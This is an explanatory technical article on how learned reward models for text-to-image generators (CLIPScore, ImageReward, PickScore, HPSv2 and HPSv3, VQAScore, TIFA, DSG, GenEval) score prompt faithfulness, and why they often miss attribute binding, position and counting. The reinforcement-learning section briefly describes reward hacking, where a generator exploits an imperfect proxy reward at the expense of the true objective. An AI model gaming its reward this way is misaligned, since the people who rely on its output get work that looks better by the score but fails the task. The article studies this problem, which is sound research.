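# Whether learned rewards for prompt faithfulness capture compositional meaning

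## How image generators are trained on learned rewards

A text-to-image generator is a model that makes a picture from a written prompt. Developers tune generators, and choose among their outputs, with a second model called a reward model, which takes an image and its prompt and returns a score. The score replaces a person's judgment, because a training run produces far more pictures than anyone could pay people to look at. Developers want the score in large part to measure prompt faithfulness, the degree to which an image satisfies its prompt.

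Take the prompt "a red cube to the left of two blue spheres, with no cone". It is short and dull, and a picture can still fail it in many ways. A faithful picture has to meet seven conditions:

- there is a cube;
- there are spheres;
- the cube is red;
- the spheres are blue;
- the spheres number exactly two;
- the cube is to the left of both spheres;
- there is no cone.

A reader could check the first two conditions from a shuffled list of the prompt's words, but would need the sentence itself to check the other five. The colour conditions are cases of attribute binding, which means assigning each property to the right object. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) describes two common binding errors: swapping, where each object gets the other's colour, and leakage, where a colour ends up on the background. A spatial relation specifies where one object lies relative to another.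 Counting requires a given number of objects of one kind. Negation requires something to be absent, so a cone in the picture is a mistake even though the word "cone" occurs in the prompt.

All of these belong to the prompt's compositional meaning, the part of its meaning that depends on how the words combine as well as which words occur. "A blue cube to the left of two red spheres, with no cone" uses exactly the same words but describes a different picture.

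A surface correlate is a feature that usually accompanies a faithful image but can also appear in a wrong one. Most good images for the cube prompt contain a cube, spheres, red and blue, and probably look tidy. A reward model could respond only to those features and still agree with a human judge much of the time.

A minimal pair, which is two prompts or two images that differ in one compositional detail, can show whether a score responds to composition or only to the objects and colours present. Ordinary examples can't separate these because a picture that matches the prompt in one respect usually matches it in the other. One test is to score a faithful picture and a version with the colours swapped between objects against the same prompt. A lower score for the swapped version shows that the score responds to binding, meaning which colour belongs to which object, while an unchanged score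 shows that it responds to what the two pictures share.

Generated pictures rarely differ in just one respect, though, and the swapped one may also be sharper or better lit. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, get round this by holding the image fixed and changing the prompt. A little algebra shows what that buys. Write the reward for image $x$ and prompt $c$ as

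$$r(x,c) = a(x) + h(c) + m(x,c),$$

where $a$ is the part due to the image alone (its polish, say), $h$ the part due to the prompt alone, and $m$ the part that depends on the two together. Comparing two images under one prompt leaves a difference in $a$ mixed up with the difference in $m$. Comparing two prompts for one image removes $a$ but leaves $h$, so a score that runs higher for one wording whatever the picture can still get some of the comparisons right by luck. Crossing two images with two prompts removes both:

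$$[r(x_1,c_1)-r(x_1,c_2)]-[r(x_2,c_1)-r(x_2,c_2)],$$

with $c_1$ describing $x_1$ and $c_2$ describing $x_2$. If the two prompts use the same words, a score that depends only on which words occur gives exactly zero here. A score that tracks compositional meaning gives a positive number.

### Similarity between two embeddings

The oldest score still in wide use comes from CLIP, a text network and an image network trained together on 400 million captioned images from the web. Training made the two networks' outputs more similar for an image and its own caption, and less similar for mismatched pairs. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman et al., 2021) used this similarity to grade captions against photographs. Text-to-image researchers then used the same calculation to grade images against their prompts.

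The text network reads the thirteen words of the cube prompt and puts out an embedding, a list of 512 numbers in the version that Hessel and colleagues used. The image network puts out another list of the same length. The score is the cosine of the angle between them, with negative values set to zero:

$$\text{CLIPScore}(x,c) = 2.5\cdot\max\big(\cos(E_{\text{img}}(x),\,E_{\text{txt}}(c)),\,0\big).$$

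The cosine is 1 when the two lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The factor of 2.5 only stretches the cosines, which in practice ran from about 0 to 0.4, over the range from 0 to 1. The two networks exchange no information before this last step. All seven conditions must be encoded in one list of numbers, and no step of the calculation checks whether the red thing is the cube.

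### Rewards fitted to people's choices

Captions do not tell anyone which of two generated pictures a person would rather have. A preference reward learns from that choice directly. A person looks at two images made for the same prompt and picks one, and the training adjusts the reward model until its scores predict such picks. The link between scores and picks is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives the probability that the winner $x_w$ beats the loser $x_l$ as

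$$P(x_w \succ x_l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(x_w,c)-r(x_l,c)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and the Bradley-Terry loss is the average of $-\log P$ over all recorded choices $(c, x_w, x_l)$. When the two scores are equal, the formula gives each image a one-half chance and the loss is 0.69. If the winner leads by 2 points the loss falls to 0.13, and if it trails by 2 the loss is 2.13, so the training mostly works on the pairs that the model has the wrong way round.

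This loss depends only on score differences between images for the same prompt. Adding ten points to every score for one prompt doesn't change it, so the choices leave the term $h(c)$ above undetermined, and a preference reward's scores for two different prompts need not share a scale. Tests that fix the image and swap the prompt therefore call for some caution, unless they also cross the images. The loss also doesn't depend on why an image was chosen. If someone picked a picture for its lighting and its spheres were red, training still raises that picture's score.

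In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) used prompts from real users. Trained annotators rated the resulting images on alignment with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked them. The reward model starts from BLIP, another image-and-text network. It combines text and image features through cross-attention before a small network turns them into one number, so it is not limited to comparing separate embeddings of the text and image.

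PickScore does compare two finished embeddings. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, built a web app in which people wrote their own prompts, saw two pictures and picked one, after which the app replaced the loser with a new picture. The score is

$$r(x,c) = T\; E_{\text{txt}}(c)\cdot E_{\text{img}}(x),$$

an inner product like CLIP's, with a learned scale $T$ and with weights that the choices have readjusted. Kirstain and colleagues write the predicted preference as $e^{r_1}/(e^{r_1}+e^{r_2})$. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_1}$ turns this into $\sigma(r_1-r_2)$, the Bradley-Terry formula again. A tie enters as half a win for each side.

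HPSv2 has the same form but was trained on different data. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, hired 57 contractors to rank images. They first had ChatGPT remove artists' names and style words from many user prompts, so that the annotators could tell what the picture was supposed to show. Their written guidance put the better-looking image first if it beat the other on looks and fidelity, or if the other was badly distorted or blurred, even when the other matched the prompt better. Alignment with the prompt decided the ranking only when the two looked about equally good. An annotator who followed these rules would rank an attractive picture with swapped colours above a blurry correct one, and the reward model would learn from that ranking. Part of the training signal therefore deliberately favoured looks over alignment with the prompt, though this does not show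 that HPSv2 ignores composition.

*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) replaces the CLIP-type network with a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text. A small network on top of the VLM produces the score. To represent uncertainty, the model gives each image a bell curve with a mean and a spread instead of a single score. The predicted preference is the sigmoid averaged over both images' curves, so a wide spread pulls the prediction towards one half. Annotators made a single choice based on aesthetics, similarity to the prompt and overall coherence.

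| Reward model | Starting network | Comparisons collected | Who chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward (2023) | BLIP | 136,892 pairs from 8,878 prompts | Trained annotators, ranking 4 to 9 images per prompt |
| PickScore (2023) | CLIP ViT-H/14 | 583,747 training examples from 37,523 prompts | 4,375 users of a web app, judging their own prompts |
| HPSv2 (2023) | CLIP ViT-H/14 | 798,090 choices | 57 contractors |
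| HPSv3 (2025) | Qwen2-VL-7B | 1.17 million pairs | 9 to 19 annotators per pair, plus picks by Midjourney users |

Sources disagree about which model HPSv3, in the last row, was trained from. Ma and colleagues say it was Qwen2-VL-7B, while Su and colleagues say it was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a later release. The difference matters to anyone comparing HPSv3 with its starting model.

### Questions put to a vision-language model

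A VLM can also serve as a reward with no preference data at all. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, paste the whole prompt into one question. For the cube prompt it reads: Does this figure show "a red cube to the left of two blue spheres, with no cone"? Please answer yes or no. A VLM produces text by assigning a probability to each possible next word, so nobody has to wait for the answer. The score, called VQAScore, is the probability of one word:

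$$\text{VQAScore}(x,c) = P(\text{"Yes"} \mid x,\, q(c)),$$

where $q(c)$ is the question. This makes the score continuous, and two pictures that would both get a "yes" can still differ. The image and the whole sentence go into the same network together. Lin and colleagues went further and trained a version in which the question can affect how the network encodes the image, where many popular models of the time encoded the image first and read the question afterwards.

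The other approach breaks the prompt up. TIFA, from Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, has a language model pull out the elements of the prompt and write two questions for each, one with the answer "yes" and one multiple-choice. For "two" in the cube prompt those might be "are there two spheres?" and "how many spheres are there?". A second language model discards questions whose answers it cannot confirm from the prompt, and then a visual question-answering model looks at the picture and answers the rest. The score is its share of correct answers:

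$$\text{TIFA}(x,c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat{A}_i(x) = A_i\big],$$

with $A_i$ the answer that the prompt implies and $\hat{A}_i(x)$ the answer from the image. Suppose each of the seven conditions yields two questions, and a picture has three spheres but is otherwise right. Then it fails two questions out of fourteen and scores 0.86. The average treats the picture as mostly correct, which is sensible as a training signal and misleading as a verdict.

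*Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) refined this approach. Its method, DSG, asks atomic questions, each covering one fact. It avoids questions like "Is there a red cube?", because a "no" could mean a missing cube or a wrong colour. The questions form a graph in which some depend on others. For example, "Is the cube red?" depends on "Is there a cube?", so DSG skips the question about colour if the answer about the cube is "no". Without that step, a question-answering model may answer that an object is absent and then report its colour.

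DSG has four types of question, covering entities, attributes (including counts), relations and global features such as lighting. Six of the seven conditions in the cube prompt fit the first three types, but the absence of a cone fits none of the four. The question writer has to ask something like "is the picture free of cones?", or ask "is there a cone?" and treat "no" as the correct answer. Whether the reward handles negation therefore depends on this step as well as on the model that answers the question from the picture.

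### Rules over detected objects

A detector-based reward examines the image largely without using language. An object detector draws a box around each object and attaches a label and a confidence, and fixed rules turn this output into a score. In GenEval, an object counts as present if the detector's confidence exceeds 0.3. For counting, Ghosh and colleagues raise the threshold to 0.9, because the detector otherwise reports too many doubtful extra objects. GenEval determines position from the centres of the boxes and requires a minimum gap, so that overlapping objects do not count as left or right of each other. For colour, the program cuts the object out, greys out the background and has CLIP choose among basic colour names, so CLIP has to judge only one property of one object.

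The score is 1 if everything checks out and 0 otherwise. Extended to the cube prompt, the rules would multiply out as

$$\mathbf{1}[n_{\text{cube}}\ge 1]\cdot\mathbf{1}[n_{\text{sphere}}=2]\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{cube red}]\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{spheres blue}]\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{cube left of spheres}]\cdot\mathbf{1}[n_{\text{cone}}=0].$$

The picture with three spheres scores 0 here, compared with 0.86 from the question list. Each factor is a hand-specified piece of compositional meaning or a precondition for one. No factor directly rewards an attractive style, though style can still affect what the detector finds.

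Rules like these cover a limited range of prompts. GenEval's prompts come from six templates, such as two objects with two colours or two objects with one position, and none contains a negation, so the last factor is an addition to GenEval. The detector recognises 80 kinds of everyday object, but not cubes, spheres or cones, so the running example would need a different detector. The rules could check almost nothing in a prompt for a melancholy fox in the style of a woodcut.

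### Selecting with a reward and training on it

The simplest way to use any of these scores leaves the generator alone. Best-of-n selection draws $n$ images for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward:

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x_i \in \{x_1,\dots,x_n\}} r(x_i,c).$$

Xu and colleagues illustrate it by choosing one picture out of 64. Kirstain and colleagues vary the random starting noise and also add phrases such as "award-winning, professional, highly detailed" to the prompt so that their candidates differ in style.

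Selection can only return a picture the generator already makes. If one in ten of its pictures for the cube prompt is faithful, 16 draws have an 81% chance of including at least one faithful picture, and a perfect reward would pick one whenever it was there. A reward that scored only looks would return a faithful picture 10% of the time if looks were unrelated to faithfulness, the same as with no selection. The difference between 10% and 81% is what judging composition correctly would add in this example.

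*ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) searches for better input noise while keeping the generator's weights fixed. It uses a generator that turns noise into an image in one step, and adjusts the noise by gradient ascent for up to about 50 rounds to raise a weighted sum of rewards from CLIP, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2. An extra term keeps the noise similar to what the generator saw in training.

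Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself. Treat the generator as a probability distribution $p_\theta(x \mid c)$ over images, where $\theta$ stands for its weights. Training looks for the weights that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim\mathcal{D},\;x\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid c)}\big[r(x,c)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid c)\big).$$

The first term is the average reward for images the generator makes from prompts in the training set $\mathcal{D}$. The second is a penalty for drifting from the original generator $p_{\text{ref}}$. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they diverge, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is needed because the reward is only a proxy for the true objective. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*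 (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as optimising an imperfect proxy in a way that makes performance on the true objective worse. A generator that stays close to the original has less opportunity to do this.

How much does the penalty protect composition? If the generator could represent any distribution at all, the maximum would lie at

$$p^{*}(x\mid c) \;\propto\; p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\; e^{\,r(x,c)/\beta}.$$

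Training thus multiplies the odds between any two pictures by $e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.5$, a one-point lead in reward multiplies a picture's odds by about 7.4. If the faithful picture and the colour-swapped one receive the same reward, their relative odds do not change, however long training runs. If the swapped picture scores slightly higher because of its lighting, the odds shift towards it. A larger $\beta$, which strengthens the penalty, makes that shift smaller but does not reverse it.

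Real training only approximates this maximum. Much recent work uses group-relative training (GRPO and its variants), which generates several images for each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Some recipes first normalise each reward separately. These methods only require the reward to be a number, so it can be an all-or-nothing rule or a count of correct answers. An older approach also requires the reward to be differentiable. ReFL, introduced by Xu and colleagues, stops the generator at a random step between 30 and 40 of its 40 denoising steps, predicts the finished image, and uses the reward's gradient to update the generator's weights. GenEval's yes-or-no rules are not differentiable, so they cannot be used this way.

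The method began with the scores from 2021 to 2024, which are still in use. In 2026, Su and colleagues list CLIP, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 among the widely used reward models, alongside HPSv3. *DEPICT* (2026) keeps VQAScore's original question as one term of a newer score. Training often combines several rewards. According to Hong and colleagues, the method Flow-GRPO combines GenEval's rules with PickScore, DanceGRPO uses CLIP with an updated HPSv2, and T2I-R1 combines a preference reward, an object detector and two scores from models that answer questions about the image.

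More recent work uses a strong general VLM inside the training loop. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) train generators on PickScore, on HPSv3 and on a dependency-aware checklist derived from DSG. Gemini-3-Pro writes the checklist questions once for each prompt, and Qwen3.5-27B answers them for every image. Ban and colleagues chose Qwen3.5-27B partly because it is easier to run at training scale.

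## Why a reward can score well without tracking how words combine

Encoder-based rewards start from networks that learned to match photographs with captions, and preference rewards then learn to predict which of two generated pictures a person would choose. A model can often do well at either task by detecting which things are in the picture and how good it looks.

### Matching photographs to captions

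CLIP trains on batches of $N$ images and their $N$ captions. The loss for image $i$ is

$$\ell_i = -\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\gamma}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\gamma}},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the cosine between image $i$ and caption $j$, and the temperature $\gamma$ sets how much a close rival counts. A matching term compares each caption with all the images. The loss is low when an image's own caption scores well above the other captions in the batch, so a lot depends on what those other captions are. If a photograph shows a horse eating grass and the rivals describe a wedding, a bus stop and a plate of noodles, the words "horse" and "grass" are enough in any order.

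A text encoder that ignored word order but was otherwise perfect would fail only when the batch also held a caption with the same words in a different order. The two captions would tie, and the loss for that image would be $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If this happened for one image in 10,000 (an invented figure), ignoring word order would add about 0.00007 to the average loss and produce almost no gradient.

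Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) made and tested this argument in *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words*. A bag of words is a text's words without their order. The researchers tested retrieval, where a model must find an image's caption in a large pool, after shuffling the words within every caption. The table gives the share of images for which the top-ranked caption was correct. COCO's test set has 5,000 images, so a random guess there would be right about once in 5,000 tries.

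| Model and test set | Captions intact | Nouns and adjectives shuffled | All words shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, COCO | 50.3% | 42.0% | 34.1% |
| BLIP, COCO | 81.4% | 71.0% | 69.0% |
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 78.4% | 69.0% | 58.7% |
| BLIP, Flickr30k | 97.2% | 91.9% | 90.2% |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe the losses as marginal, which is accurate for BLIP but understates the loss for CLIP, whose COCO score fell by about a third. Some of that drop may occur only because scrambled text is unfamiliar to a network trained on sentences. Either way, most of the retrieval score doesn't depend on word order. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Tejankar and colleagues, who trained contrastive models on bags of words instead of captions and found little harm to image classification.

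If the cause is a shortage of easily confused alternatives, adding some should help. Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO, adding captions with swapped nouns or phrases (for example, one in which a horse drank the grass) and including similar-looking images in the batches. They then tested it on pairs such as "the dog is behind the tree" and "the tree is behind the dog". Average accuracy across relations rose from 59% to 80%. Fine-tuning on COCO without these additions raised it to only 64%, so most of the improvement came from the additions.

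The gains varied widely by relation, though. Accuracy rose from 57% to 100% on "eating" and from 47% to 99% on "wearing". On "to the left of", with 7,741 test cases, it rose only from 49% to 50%, and on "behind" it fell from 56% to 29%. Anyone can reject "the grass is eating the horse" without seeing the image, but judging "the cube is to the left of the sphere" requires it. Part of the improvement may therefore come from a preference for plausible sentences, which belongs to the prompt-only term $h(c)$.

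### A text embedding that is only a sum of words

In the extreme case, each word has a fixed vector and the text embedding is their sum:

$$v_{\text{red}}+v_{\text{cube}}+v_{\text{blue}}+v_{\text{sphere}} \;=\; v_{\text{blue}}+v_{\text{cube}}+v_{\text{red}}+v_{\text{sphere}}.$$

"Red cube, blue sphere" and "blue cube, red sphere" then have the same embedding, and every image gets the same score for both. Call the prompts $c_1$ and $c_2$, and let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be pictures that satisfy them. Since $r(x_1,c_1)=r(x_1,c_2)$ and $r(x_2,c_1)=r(x_2,c_2)$,

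$$[r(x_1,c_1)-r(x_2,c_1)]+[r(x_2,c_2)-r(x_1,c_2)]=0.$$

Each bracket is the faithful picture's score minus the other picture's score under one of the prompts, and the two brackets sum to zero. The image network might still score $x_1$ higher than $x_2$, perhaps because red cubes were common in its training data. If $x_1$ scores 0.3 higher under the prompt it matches, it also scores 0.3 higher under the prompt it doesn't match. A generator trained on this reward would drift towards producing the same picture for both prompts.

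If the image embedding is also a sum over the colours and shapes present, $x_1$ and $x_2$ score the same under either prompt, so a generator trained on this reward would get no signal to distinguish them.

CLIP's text network is a transformer that receives each word together with its position, so it can do more than add up each word's separate contribution. Such a sum describes the scores fairly well, but it turned out to be wrong as a description of the embeddings themselves.

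### Binding is present in each encoder and lost between them

*CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but Not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) first reproduced CLIP's failure to match attributes to objects. CLIP was shown computer-generated scenes of two objects and had to choose between the correct caption and one with the attributes swapped. It chose correctly 50% to 58% of the time on three datasets, compared with 50% for guessing.

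They then examined each encoder separately using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on embeddings while the network that produced them stays frozen. If a probe can predict a fact, the embeddings contain that fact in an accessible form. One probe predicted the colour of the cube, another the colour of the sphere, and so on, and the test scenes used combinations that were not in the probes' training data. The probes were right at least 95% of the time on image embeddings and at least 99% on text embeddings. If an embedding recorded only which two colours were present, a probe could do no better than chance, which is 50%.

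As a check, Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders to recognise which attributes were present without linking them to objects. Probes on those encoders reached 66% for images and 85% for text. The text figure is far above 50%, so a text encoder can evidently keep much binding information that its training didn't require. A successful probe shows that the information exists, but not whether anything downstream uses it.

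A visual search test gives stronger evidence about CLIP's image embeddings. For example, a scene full of green spheres and red cubes may or may not also contain one red sphere. The words "red", "green", "cube" and "sphere" fit the scene either way. A linear classifier on the image embeddings detected the odd sphere with over 80% accuracy in scenes of up to 35 objects, while comparing the same embeddings with captions did no better than chance.

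How can two embeddings both contain the binding when their inner product doesn't reflect it? A toy example with three coordinates shows one way. Let $s=+1$ stand for a red cube with a blue sphere and $s=-1$ for the reverse, and let $w$ stand for everything the two scenes share. Suppose that the image encoder writes the binding in the second coordinate and the text encoder writes it in the third:

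$$f_{\text{img}}=(w,\,s,\,0),\qquad f_{\text{txt}}=(w,\,0,\,s'),\qquad f_{\text{img}}\cdot f_{\text{txt}}=w^2.$$

Each binding coordinate is multiplied by zero, so it contributes nothing to the product. If a matrix $A$ moves the text's third coordinate into second place, the product becomes $w^2+ss'$, which is $w^2+1$ when the bindings agree and $w^2-1$ when they don't.

Koishigarina and colleagues propose a repair, LABCLIP, that does this at full size. It scores a pair as $f_{\text{img}}\cdot A f_{\text{txt}}$ and trains only $A$, starting from the identity matrix and using captions with swapped attributes as the wrong answers. Accuracy on the three synthetic datasets rose to between 94% and 97%. The matrix has about 590,000 entries, whereas fine-tuning all of CLIP adjusted 428 million weights. As the toy example would suggest, the cosines between the weights of the image and text probes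 also rose, from 0.09–0.20 to 0.65–0.78.

The gain was smaller with real photographs. On the part of the SugarCrepe benchmark that swaps words between objects, accuracy rose from 62% to 74%, and the repaired model became slightly worse at classifying single objects. *TIE* (2026) describes a related gap inside the text encoder. Similarities between the final embeddings of individual words barely separate attributes that belong to an object from those that don't, but the attention between those words in the first layer helps tell them apart.

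Not everyone accepts that a linear repair could work. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that no space of this type can represent both basic content and binding. Their proof treats the embedding of a two-object scene as a rescaled sum of the two objects' embeddings. It also assumes that making an object red adds the same vector whatever the object is. Leaving out the scale factors, this gives

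$$(\text{cube}+\text{red})+(\text{sphere}+\text{blue})=(\text{cube}+\text{blue})+(\text{sphere}+\text{red}),$$

so the scenes coincide, and Kang and colleagues conclude that re-projecting the embeddings cannot help. The conclusion follows if the premises hold, but no probe could separate two identical embeddings, and the probes do separate them. At least one premise must fail for the real CLIP.

*How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) finds that CLIP embeds a scene roughly as the sum of its objects' embeddings. Such sums account for about 90% of the variance in CLIP's text embeddings and for 75% to 84% in its image embeddings of one synthetic dataset. If each object's embedding were also an exact sum, such as "red" plus "cube", the scene's embedding would not record which colour belongs to which shape. CLIP's object embeddings do contain a component that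 depends on the particular combination of colour and shape, but it follows no simple rule. Uselis and colleagues compare this to memorising each object separately, and think it is why the image and text encoders fail to agree on that component.

That casts some doubt on how well LABCLIP's matrix would generalise to unfamiliar combinations. Koishigarina and colleagues say their CLEVR experiment tests the matrix only on binding, unlike an earlier experiment that also required generalisation. But the two-encoder design doesn't prevent such generalisation. When Uselis and colleagues trained small models from scratch on synthetic scenes that were varied enough, the models learned to bind new combinations by multiplying colour and shape information instead of adding it.

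CLIPScore still uses the unrepaired inner product when it serves as a reward. PickScore and HPSv2 also use an inner product, but preference training has changed their weights and could in principle have aligned the binding information in their two encoders. Whether it did depends on what a model can learn from people's choices.

### What one human choice trains

Su and colleagues make the image-only part of a reward precise by averaging over prompts:

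$$a(x)=\mathbb{E}_{c}[r(x,c)],\qquad \tilde r(x,c)=r(x,c)-a(x).$$

Here $a(x)$ is how well picture $x$ scores whatever the prompt, and the residual $\tilde r$ is everything that depends on the prompt. For an ordinary preference pair, two images made for the same prompt, the winner's lead is

$$z=\underbrace{a(x_w)-a(x_l)}_{\text{looks}}+\underbrace{\tilde r(x_w,c)-\tilde r(x_l,c)}_{\text{match}}.$$

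The Bradley-Terry loss is $-\log\sigma(z)$, and its derivative with respect to $z$ is $-(1-\sigma(z))$. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the model's weights is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}=-(1-\sigma(z))\big[\nabla a(x_w)-\nabla a(x_l)+\nabla\tilde r(x_w,c)-\nabla\tilde r(x_l,c)\big].$$

The same factor scales the training signal for both parts of the reward, looks and prompt match. A lead of 2 points lowers the loss equally whether it comes from lighting or from having the right number of spheres. The factor also shrinks as the winner's lead grows. If looks alone put the winner 3 points ahead, the factor is about 0.05, compared with 0.5 for a tie, so the pair trains the match part about a tenth as strongly as a pair of equally attractive pictures would.

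Now keep one image and compare a correct prompt $c_w$ with an incorrect one $c_l$. The term $a(x)$ occurs in both scores and cancels, which leaves

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}=-(1-\sigma(z))\big[\nabla\tilde r(x,c_w)-\nabla\tilde r(x,c_l)\big],\qquad z=\tilde r(x,c_w)-\tilde r(x,c_l).$$

No change in $a$ can lower this loss, which is why Su and colleagues add pairs of this kind to preference training. However, the same weights compute both parts of the reward, so an update aimed at $\tilde r$ may also change $a$. $\tilde r$ also still contains the prompt-only term $h(c)$, so a model could lower the loss on badly built pairs by learning which sentences sound plausible, as may have happened in the example of the horse and the grass.

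A reward may register composition only weakly. For example, the part of its score that measures match with the prompt might be 0.25 when the picture is faithful and −0.25 when the colours are swapped. Suppose the generator makes one picture of each kind for "red cube, blue sphere", and the swapped one has better lighting, worth 1.5 points. The swapped picture then scores 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0 points higher overall, so the model assigns a probability of $\sigma(1.0)=0.73$ to it being the preferred picture.

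When the same reward scores one picture against two captions, it ranks the right caption first every time, by 0.5, so it would pass a caption test and still rank the wrong picture first. Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning both compare pictures made for one prompt, so 0.73 is the relevant figure for them. The match gap would have to exceed 1.5, more than three times its present size, to reverse the ranking of the pictures.

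Suppose a person picks the faithful picture from these two, and the pair goes into the training set. The loss is high and the update is large, but it raises both $a$ and the match score for the faithful picture. Training could fit this choice by learning that flat lighting is attractive. Only a varied set of such choices, in which the better-looking picture gets the composition wrong, would rule that out.

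Pairs like that may be a small minority. In a hypothetical dataset, the two pictures match the prompt equally well in 80% of pairs, so people choose the better-looking one. In the other 20%, people choose the more faithful picture, which is also the better-looking one half the time. A reward that measured only looks would predict 90% of these choices correctly. Instructions that often put looks first, like those for HPSv2, would make the share of informative pairs even smaller.

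### The same score from different solutions

Su and colleagues give a real example of this ambiguity. They trained two reward models from the same vision-language model, with the same settings and human choices, but gave one of them additional pairs that shared an image. Both correctly predicted 66.3% of held-out human choices, the measure developers usually use to compare such models. On tests of composition, position and counting, however, one averaged 78.4% and the other 85.3%.

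Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) prove the same point for contrastive training in *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens*. They assume unlimited data and a smooth, reversible process that generates images and captions from shared content. Under these assumptions, if an ideal text encoder exists, so does another that reaches the same optimum of the training objective but gives some captions and their word-swapped versions identical embeddings. They prove similar results for replacing a word and for adding one, including "no". Chen and colleagues state that the objective does not determine which encoder training will find.

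Chen and colleagues also looked for signs of the blind encoder in practice by measuring how easily a classifier can tell captions from their swapped versions by their embeddings. By its usual definition, their scale runs from 0 (indistinguishable) to 2 (perfectly separable). Ordinary training gave 1.06, and training with swapped captions gave 1.91. They take the lower figure as evidence that the blind encoder exists. But by that definition, 1.06 means the classifier was right about three times in four, which fits a text encoder that keeps binding information better than one that has discarded it.

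These arguments show that a shortcut would be good enough for the training objective, but not that any particular model relies on one, and models trained in broadly similar ways do differ. Yuksekgonul and colleagues asked models to choose between a correct caption and one in which two objects had swapped adjectives, so that the cat was "open" and the door "crouched". CLIP was right 62% of the time, and BLIP, whose training also includes a contrastive loss, was right 88% of the time.

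## Tests that change one colour, position or number

The results for CLIP and BLIP on swapped adjectives come from general image-and-text networks, not reward models. Researchers run similar tests on reward models to find out what affects their scores. The model scores either a correct and an incorrect caption for the same picture (a caption test) or two pictures for the same prompt, which only one of them matches (a picture test).

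Picture tests are closer to how developers use rewards, but caption tests are easier to build because changing a sentence takes much less work than making a second picture that differs in only one way.

### One picture, two captions

Su and colleagues ran caption tests on CLIP and several preference rewards. A reward passes an item if the correct caption gets the higher score, so guessing passes 50%. The items come from existing tests, which Su and colleagues rewrote as pairs of captions where necessary:

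- Winoground has 400 examples, which four experts wrote for Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*. Each has two captions with the same words in a different order, such as "the tree is in the shopping cart" and its reverse, with the cart up in the tree, and a picture for each.
- For SugarCrepe, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SugarCrepe*, had ChatGPT alter captions of photographs to make 7,512 items. Some alterations add a thing that isn't there (a robot toy beside the teddy bear). Others replace a word, so that a man who sits at his laptop stands at it. The swap items exchange two parts of the caption, so that a woman looking at an elephant becomes an elephant looking at a woman.
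- WhatsUp comes from Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?* Its photographs differ only in where things are, such as a dog under a table and the same dog on top of it.
- CountBench, from *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023), has 60 images for each number from two to ten, with captions such as "set of ten high back lucite dining chairs".
- CV-Bench is a collection of questions about images, from which Su and colleagues used the ones on counting and on spatial relations.

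The table gives the percentage of items that each model passed. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in the last row, is a general VLM without preference training. Su and colleagues asked it whether the picture was a good image of the caption and used the probability of "Yes" as the score.

| Model | Winoground | SugarCrepe, swaps | WhatsUp | Counting, CV-Bench | Counting, CountBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 55.4 | 71.9 | 48.9 | 57.8 | 82.6 |
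| ImageReward | 56.8 | 83.9 | 52.0 | 55.6 | 63.4 |
| PickScore | 54.6 | 64.9 | 50.6 | 52.8 | 73.8 |
| HPSv2 | 54.2 | 67.0 | 50.0 | 56.2 | 79.9 |
| HPSv3 | 66.9 | 72.1 | 85.9 | 62.7 | 87.2 |
| VQAScore | 72.9 | 86.1 | 84.6 | 63.4 | 66.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83.4 | 95.7 | 97.0 | 70.5 | 85.9 |

The four older scores, from CLIP to HPSv2, usually detect a caption that mentions something absent from the picture. They passed 82% to 96% of SugarCrepe's added-word items and 81% to 88% of its replaced-word items. A model can pass these items by checking the caption's words against the picture's contents. The four scores did no better than guessing on position, with 49% to 52% on WhatsUp and 49% to 54% on CV-Bench's spatial questions. According to *Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026), several earlier tests had already found that models of this kind do worst on left and right.

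ImageReward's 83.9% on swaps is too high for a score that only checks for objects. If its choice was random whenever it couldn't distinguish the two captions, it distinguished them in about 68% of items. Nearly three quarters of the swap items (666 of 912) exchange attributes and the rest exchange objects, so this is mostly evidence about binding. The ability evidently doesn't extend to position, and it may well predate the preference training, because ImageReward started from BLIP, which was already good at swapped adjectives.

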